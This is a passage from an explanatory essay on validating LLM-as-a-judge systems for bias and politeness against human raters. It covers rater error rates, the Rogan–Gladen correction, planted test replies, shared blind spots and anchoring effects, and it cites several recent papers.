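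Larger samples couldn't expose the fault because every new pair had it too. The experiment with Gemini's answers seemed to confirm the effect because Gemini wrote them without the limit. Combining the three judges made the problem harder to see because their majority vote was right 96% of the time on the faulty pairs.

People would probably have noticed that the answers stopped mid-sentence, but a form that accepts only "A" or "B" would have recorded a choice anyway. A button marked "I can't rate this" would let validators report such faults.

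When a model fails to write a biased or rude reply as asked, the failure can be less visible. A model asked for a condescending reply may soften it into one that is only informal, but the answer key will still label it condescending. Suppose 10 of 40 replies requested as biased are in fact fair. A validator who catches 80% of the biased replies and wrongly flags 10% of the fair ones will flag 25 of the 40, so the company will estimate the validator's sensitivity at 63% instead of 80%. Also, if 70% of the replies requested as biased are shorter than the fair ones, a judge could score well by flagging short replies.

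Ballı recommends that researchers read 15 to 20 raw texts from each model, language and prompt before computing any statistics. To have probability $C$ of seeing at least one faulty text when a share $p$ of them is faulty, they must read

$$n \geq \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

texts. For 99% certainty, that means 13 texts if 30% are faulty and 44 if 10% are. In the training set that Zhou and colleagues checked, 13% of the rewrites lacked the intended feature. At that rate it would take 34 texts, and the reader would also have to recognise the failure. A truncated answer is obvious, but whether a remark is condescending may be the very thing on which validators disagree.

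Ballı also tested a safer way to make false answers, which is to change true ones by a fixed rule. A script replaced the first number in each sentence of a set of 50, except for 20 that Ballı made it skip at random. Comparing each sentence with its original identified all 20. The company could similarly replace "on strike" with a loaded phrase and check automatically that the words had changed. This check would not show how the edit affects readers, so people who don't know which replies the company edited would still have to rate them. Replies made by rule may also sound unnatural or cover only the faults that someone thought to write rules for.

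### Sharing a scale without giving away the answer

Without definitions and examples, validators may each mean something different by "biased" or "polite", as the crowd workers who rated news sentences for Spinde and colleagues seem to have done. A company would run this risk if it responded to these effects by telling its validators as little as possible.

Two of *CoBia*'s annotators used one automated judge's prompt, which asked whether an output was biased. The other two used another judge's prompt, which asked whether the output supported or contradicted the derogatory claim. Each pair agreed more with the judge whose prompt they had read. This suggests that sharing a judge's definition with validators can raise their agreement with that judge, though with only two people per prompt, the result could partly reflect differences between the people.

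That higher agreement can help the company check whether the judge applies a definition the way people do, but it doesn't show that the definition is good. If a generalisation is defined as harmless unless it restricts somebody, the judge and the validators may all pass the remark about asking a grandchild for help, and customers may still object to it.

The company can find out what validators notice on their own by starting with an open question. Validators would first read a batch of replies, rate each one overall and comment on anything that seemed wrong. They would then receive the definitions and check the same replies for specific faults, which would show what they could see once they knew what to look for. The order can't be reversed, because people who have read a definition of condescension will keep looking for it.

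The definitions should cover several faults, and validators should check every reply for all of them, including replies the company believes are sound. The examples should come from outside the validation set and include some acceptable replies that resemble faulty ones. For instance, the company could show "You may want to ask a grandchild to help with the router settings" next to a reply that offers a home visit to a customer who has said they find the settings difficult. Both suggest help, but only the first assumes the customer needs it because of their age.

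Each score on the politeness scale needs an example that the judge hasn't labelled. The validators' scores for a few practice replies would show whether they understand the scale.

To measure how much the wording of the definition matters, the company could give half of its validators the judge's definition and the other half a definition written by people outside the project. If the judge agrees equally well with both halves, its agreement doesn't depend on the wording of its definition. If it agrees much better with the first half, part of that agreement comes from the instructions.

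## What flawed human ratings do to a calibrated judge

Validators make mistakes even when they follow a careful procedure. Suppose the broadband company has its validators rate 1,000 replies without seeing the judge's verdicts, and 200 of the replies are biased. The validators do as well as Validator A did in the first test, with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.95. That sensitivity isn't a harsh assumption, since untrained readers in one experiment found only a quarter of the biased words. The validators flag 120 of the biased replies and 40 of the sound ones, 160 in all. The company has no answer key, so it treats their verdicts as correct.

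### How a perfect judge comes to look mediocre

The company now tests a judge that, unknown to anyone, makes no mistakes at all.

| | Validators flag the reply | Validators pass the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge flags it | 120 | 80 |
| Perfect judge passes it | 40 | 760 |

The judge and the validators agree on 880 replies, or 88%, with a kappa of about 0.59. The judge appears to raise 80 false alarms and miss 40 biased replies. Another judge that makes exactly the validators' mistakes agrees with them on every reply, so the company would choose it even though it misses 80 biased replies.

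Calibrating a judge to human ratings can make it worse if it was more accurate than the raters. The company reads the 80 apparent false alarms, finds "You may want to ask a grandchild to help with the router settings" among them, and adds a line to the prompt saying that friendly suggestions about relatives are fine. The judge then agrees with the raters more often. If the company continues until they agree completely, a judge that was perfect will miss 80 biased replies and wrongly flag 40 sound ones.

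Agreement with the validators also rises little when a judge improves. A judge that has the validators' error rates, but whose mistakes are unrelated to theirs, agrees with them on 82.8% of replies. Raising its sensitivity from 0.60 to 0.90 would let it catch 60 more biased replies, but would raise agreement only to 84%. If the validators caught fewer than half of the biased replies, catching more of them would lower the judge's agreement. With a human sensitivity of 0.40, a perfect judge agrees with the validators on 84% of replies, while a judge that marks every reply as unbiased agrees on 88%. Kappa is correctly higher for the perfect judge, at 0.41 versus 0, but it is highest for a judge that copies the validators' mistakes.

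Results for real judges look similar. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on three benchmarks. One, MT-Bench, records which of two answers human experts preferred. Another, JudgeBench, records which answer is objectively correct. The judges' kappas ranged only from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench, but from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.49 on MT-Bench and 0.88 on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

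Noisy human preferences may limit even an excellent judge's score, just as the validators' mistakes limit the perfect judge's score to 0.59. But judges also answer different questions on each benchmark, so the comparison doesn't prove this.

Norman and colleagues also found that raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points on MT-Bench, and they attribute the gap to chance agreement. Chance can't explain all of the gap, because with three equally common labels, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78, well above the roughly 0.48 they report. Their raw figure leaves out the pairs that people called a tie, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

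Developers can therefore pick the wrong judge by choosing the one that agrees most with people. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, an earlier version of their paper on rating indeterminacy, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity. The judge favoured by the usual validation methods performed 34% worse than the one they chose by allowing for more than one acceptable rating. They measured performance by how a developer would use the judge, for example by how often it would block the same outputs as people.

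Their model also shows what it would take to undo human mistakes. It treats the recorded ratings $O$ as the result of three things:

$$O = F(E\,\theta^*)$$

Here $\theta^*$ describes the answers that raters would accept if they were careful, $E$ contains the rates at which they make mistakes, and $F$ represents the effect of forced choice. Recovering $\theta^*$ from $O$ requires information about both $E$ and $F$. If every rater accepts exactly one answer to a yes/no question, $F$ drops out and $E$ contains only sensitivity and specificity.

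### Working back to the true share

In that simple case, the company can estimate how many replies are really biased. Let $p$ be the true share of biased replies and $q$ the share that validators flag. Their flags come from biased replies that they catch and sound replies that they flag by mistake:

$$q = Se \cdot p + (1 - Sp)(1 - p)$$

where $Se$ is sensitivity and $Sp$ is specificity. Solving for $p$ gives

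$$p = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1} = \frac{0.16 + 0.95 - 1}{0.60 + 0.95 - 1} = \frac{0.11}{0.55} = 0.20$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. It recovers the correct share, 20%, but doesn't identify the 80 biased replies the validators missed. The company could use it to correct a monthly report, but not to correct the judge's individual verdicts.

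The formula assumes that each reply either is or isn't biased, that validators do better than chance ($Se + Sp > 1$), and that their error rates stay the same from one batch to the next. Suppose validators catch 90% of loaded words and 30% of presuppositions. Their sensitivity is 0.60 on a batch with equal numbers of each. If presuppositions make up three quarters of the biased replies next month, sensitivity falls to 0.45 and validators flag 130 replies. The formula then gives 14.5%, and the company wrongly concludes that bias has fallen.

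Above all, the company has to know the validators' error rates, and it can't work them out from the ratings. The validators would also flag 160 replies if only 100 were biased and they had a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90. Comparing them with the judge isn't enough to find the error rates, because the judge may make the same mistakes. The validators would then appear to have a sensitivity and specificity of 1, and the formula would leave the 16% unchanged. The company needs some replies that it knows from another source to be biased or unbiased.

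### How many planted replies the company needs

The company can plant replies that it has made biased on purpose and count how many the validators catch. To estimate a sensitivity near $Se$ to within a margin $m$, with 95% confidence, it needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, Se(1-Se)}{m^2}$$

Estimating a sensitivity of 60% to within 10 percentage points takes about 92 biased replies. The 40 planted replies in the first test would give a margin of 15 points, so if the measured sensitivity were 60%, the true value could be anywhere from 45% to 75%.

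Specificity must be estimated even more carefully, because most replies are sound. If the company thought the validators' specificity was 0.90 instead of 0.95, the formula would give 12% instead of 20%. Estimating a specificity near 0.95 to within two percentage points takes about 456 replies known to be sound.

Even with 92 biased replies and 456 sound ones, the estimate of 20% has a margin of about six points either way. The uncorrected 16% has a margin of about two points, so it looks more precise, but its range doesn't include the true figure.

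The automatic check that Ballı used on altered texts can confirm that the company's edits were made. Someone still has to establish that the new wording is unfair, ideally using evidence other than the validators' reactions, such as a record that the regulator's view of the prices is disputed.

Planted faults may also be easier to spot than natural ones. If validators catch 80% of the planted faults but only 60% of the natural ones, the formula gives 14.7%. The company should therefore plant faults that resemble the bias in its real traffic, including the subtle forms, rather than fill the test with obvious slurs.

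Politeness is harder to plant because no outside evidence settles whether a text is polite. The company could ask a large, representative group of customers to rate the texts, then compare a small panel's ratings with theirs. That would show how well the panel represents customers, which is usually what the company wants to know about politeness.

### Corrections that trust the human labels

Several recent methods use a similar calculation in the other direction, taking people's labels as correct and adjusting the judge. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, do this to decide whether a model's failure rate is below a set limit. People label a small sample, which gives the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate (TPR and FPR, for true and false positive rates). The judge then labels a much larger sample. A model whose failure rate is exactly at the limit $\alpha$ would lead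 the judge to flag a share of

$$\alpha' = FPR + (TPR - FPR)\,\alpha$$

With a TPR of 0.90, an FPR of 0.05 and a limit of 10%, the judge should flag 13.5% of the outputs from a model exactly at the limit. The method sets the pass threshold below 13.5% to allow for sampling error. If people have labelled 20 faulty and 180 sound outputs and the judge has labelled 10,000, the model passes only if the judge flags less than about 10.8%. Nearly all of this reduction comes from the small human sample, so having the judge label another 10,000 outputs would hardly help. Feng and colleagues prove that the method wrongly passes a failing model only about 5% of the time, apart from approximation errors that shrink as the samples grow.

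That guarantee counts failures by the human labels. Measured against the validators' labels for the 1,000 replies, the perfect judge has a TPR of 120/160, or 0.75, and an FPR of 80/840, or about 0.095. It correctly flags 20% of replies, and the correction changes this to

$$\frac{0.20 - 0.095}{0.75 - 0.095} \approx 0.16$$

The method has replaced the right answer with the validators' wrong one. If the company's limit were 18%, then with large enough samples the model would pass, even though 20% of its replies are biased.

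The correction distorts changes over time even more. If the true share falls to 10% next month, the perfect judge flags 10%, but the same correction gives 0.7%. The judge's apparent errors are the validators' errors, and the judge's apparent error rate depends on the share of replies that are biased.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that any bias in the human labels carries over into the certificate. They suggest that methods for subjective tasks may have to treat the true label as unknown. Their experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot answers also show that if a judge is poor enough, a developer does better to use the human labels alone than to correct the judge.

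In the same experiments, an alternative called *prediction-powered inference* often detected acceptable models more reliably. Its basic form takes the share of the large sample that the judge flags and adds the average difference between human and judge labels in the small sample. For the perfect judge, this gives 20% + (16% − 20%), or 16% again.

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had better human labels in *Beyond Consensus*. They asked 14 models to write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school students, then had the same models judge all the feedback. Experts spent about 200 hours labelling the feedback from five of the models, and labels for a sixth already existed. The judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback, which Jain and colleagues call *agreeableness bias*.

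Such a judge can still seem accurate. About 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that passes 96% of valid feedback and 75% of invalid feedback will pass 94.4% of all feedback, close to the 92.5% that is actually valid, and its verdict will be correct for about 91% of items.

Jain and colleagues corrected for this with a regression that estimates every model's share of valid feedback and every judge's error rates. The equation for each pair of models has the same form as the one behind Rogan–Gladen. Without any human labels, the largest error in the estimated shares was 15.8 percentage points, because the regression reproduced the judges' leniency. Labels for one model's feedback made the regression as accurate as the best voting scheme, and labels for five models reduced the error on the sixth to 1.2 points.

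The last figure is less impressive than it sounds because the six models were alike. Guessing that the sixth model would match the mean of the other five would have been off by only 2.3 points on average. The method also assumes that a judge's error rates are the same whichever model wrote the feedback. But the failure without labels is good evidence that agreement among judges can't replace an independent check.

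*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) corrects a judge's confidence when it compares two answers. Suppose that when the first answer is longer and the judge is 70% confident that people will prefer it, they do so only 55% of the time. The method lowers the judge's confidence for such pairs and makes similar adjustments for many other groups of pairs at once. It defines a judge's bias as the gap between its confidence and human preference. If validators rate padded apologies too highly, the method will treat a judge that doesn't as biased and correct it. The gains in accuracy don't rule this out, because the paper measures accuracy against human preferences too.

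Developers can also show human ratings to the judge, as in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, where the judge scored 90,000 chatbot replies. For each reply, a program picked three of the 36 human-rated items to match the chatbot's persona, the topic and the stage of the conversation. The judge received all five people's scores and reasons for each item, so it could learn where people disagreed.

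On a seven-point scale, the judge's scores differed from the human average by 0.6 points for inappropriate communication (a correlation of 0.93) and 0.8 points for harm (0.88). For how human the chatbot seemed, they differed by 2 points (0.54). Individual raters correlated at 0.67 on that quality, so the average of five raters should be fairly stable, and noise in the human ratings can't explain most of the judge's difficulty.

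The examples give a few ratings a lot of influence. On average, each of the 36 items served as an example about 7,500 times. If all five raters had missed a veiled insult in one item, their mistake could have affected thousands of scores.

The table compares what these methods assume, and what the validators' 80 misses would do to each if the broadband company used it.

| Method | What it assumes about human labels | Effect of the 80 misses |
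|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, applied to validators | Wrong at known, steady rates | Corrects the total, but can't identify the 80 |
| Guerdan and colleagues' model | May contain mistakes, at the same rates for every rater | Can correct the total if the company knows the rates |
| Feng and colleagues | Correct | May certify a model that is over the limit |
| Prediction-powered inference | Correct on average | Estimates 16% |
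| Jain and colleagues | Correct for the models that people labelled | Misjudges how many faults the judges catch |
| *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* | Correct by definition | Makes the judge less confident about similar faults |
| *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* | Informative even where raters disagree | Shows the judge biased replies as examples of fair ones |

### Mistakes that a whole panel makes

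Whether a company can avoid these problems by hiring more validators depends on why validators miss biased replies. Suppose there are two panels, and every validator has a sensitivity of 0.60. On the first panel, validators miss biased replies independently of one another. On the second, 60 of the 200 biased replies contain presuppositions that no validator would recognise, and each validator has a six in seven chance of catching each of the other 140.

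| | Independent misses | 60 replies that everyone misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of each validator | 60% | 60% |
| Kappa between two validators | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| Biased replies caught by a majority of 5 | 68% | 68% |
| Biased replies caught by a majority of 51 | about 93% | 70% |

When validators make mistakes independently, the mistakes fall on different replies, so a large panel outvotes most of them. Adding validators doesn't help a panel with a shared blind spot, because the extra validators cast the same wrong vote on the 60 difficult replies. That panel still has the higher kappa, so a company that checked only agreement would think it the better one. Testing both panels on planted presuppositions would reveal the difference, because the panel with independent mistakes would catch more than half of them and the panel with the blind spot would catch none.

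Models share mistakes too. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, all 14 judges missed the same 26% of the invalid feedback. If each judge had independently caught 20% of the invalid feedback, all 14 would have missed only about 4%. A majority vote therefore helped little. Marking feedback invalid whenever at least four judges objected worked better, but still caught only 31% of the invalid feedback.

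An answer key built from agreement among judges would hide such mistakes. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models decide whether answers to 600 difficult questions were correct, using 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort. Whenever at least 90% of the combinations agreed, their shared verdict became the correct label. This settled 553 questions, and people resolved the other 47. The judges then scored 96.5% on average. Each judge also saw the verified answer and mostly had to compare the two answers, which makes the procedure less circular. Bias judgments have no verified answer to compare against, so the same rule would label the judges' shared mistakes as correct.

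Their other experiment compared judges with human ratings of 501 sentences for sentiment, each rated by 10 people, and 521 for toxicity, each rated by 15. Across 240 judge designs, the average score was only 0.11 points away from the human average on a seven-point scale. Individual raters agreed less about toxicity (alpha 0.68) than about sentiment (0.86), but the average of 15 toxicity ratings should have a reliability of about 0.97.

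Such averages are a good standard for how most readers react to a sentence, but not for faults that most readers overlook. Even this kind of check seems rare. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis that found that fewer than 8% of language-generation studies using a model as a judge had explicitly validated it against people.

### When agreement comes from copying

Validators who see the judge's labels can acquire its mistakes as well as their own. Suppose that they would agree with the judge on a share $A$ of replies if they worked blind, but that they copy the displayed label with probability $a$. Agreement then becomes

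$$A' = a + (1 - a)A$$

If validators copy the judge's labels half of the time, their agreement with the judge rises from 80% to 90%, although the judge is no better. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, rises in the same way if the judge and the validators flag equal shares of replies.

The formula can also be written as $A + a(1-A)$, which shows that copying matters only on replies where validators would otherwise have disagreed. If validators copy mostly when unsure, and are most often unsure about those replies, the relevant $a$ is higher than their overall rate of copying.

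Validators who copy a judge's labels can make a poor judge look better than a perfect one. Suppose a judge catches half of the 200 biased replies and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to the validators'. Validators who can't see its labels agree with it on 82.4% of replies. If they see the labels and copy half of them, agreement rises to 91.2%. A perfect judge checked blind would score only 88%, so a company that had checked the poor judge with its labels showing might keep it instead of switching.

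The company could also estimate $a$ using the deliberately wrong labels that Dietz and colleagues proposed. If validators would contradict 70% of these labels without seeing them, but contradict only 35% when they do see them, then $a$ is 0.5. The company could then calculate $A$ from $A'$.

Automated judges can be influenced in the same way. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a score from an earlier evaluation. The earlier score was random and always below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average with this information. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell the most, by 0.71 points, and it accepted texts 22 percentage points less often.

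For one creative-writing text examined more closely, GPT-4.1 lowered its own score by about the same amount whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9, so the presence of an earlier score mattered far more than its value. This differs from the insufficient adjustment that Tversky and Kahneman described in people, where a more extreme number should shift the judgment more.

Kapetanovic and colleagues then used real business messages that people had labelled as compliant, drifting from their stated purpose or prohibited. An older model had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it judged the messages without the earlier label, but only 11.3% when the prompt included it, a relative drop of 48%. In a separate set of 219 messages, GPT-4.1 labelled 167 correctly on its own. When the researchers added a wrong label to the prompt, GPT-4.1 adopted it for 17 of those 167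 messages (10.18%).

The wrong label always came with the attempt number and the note about a revision, so it may not be responsible for the whole effect. The note alone doesn't seem to explain the effect, since GPT-4.1 corrected 23% of the errors when it saw only the note. The 48% and 10.18% figures also come from one model that is now old, tested on one company's data.

Telling the judge to ignore the earlier information had mixed results. In the test on business messages, GPT-4.1 changed 4.3% of its correct labels to the wrong one with this instruction, compared with 10.2% without it. In a test on one summary, the instruction didn't reduce the drop in scores, and asking the model to reason step by step made the drop larger. The most direct safeguard is to leave earlier verdicts out of the prompt.

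This matters for calibration because a company may run its judge again on replies that already have labels. If the prompt includes the validators' verdicts on the same replies, the judge can copy them, and agreement will rise by the same formula. If the company adds a second judge and puts the first judge's verdicts in its prompt, the two may make the same mistakes, and a vote between them will correct fewer errors. Examples with human scores, like those in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, concern other replies, but they can still pull the judge's scores up or down. The company should therefore check that the judge gives a reply much the same score when the examples change.
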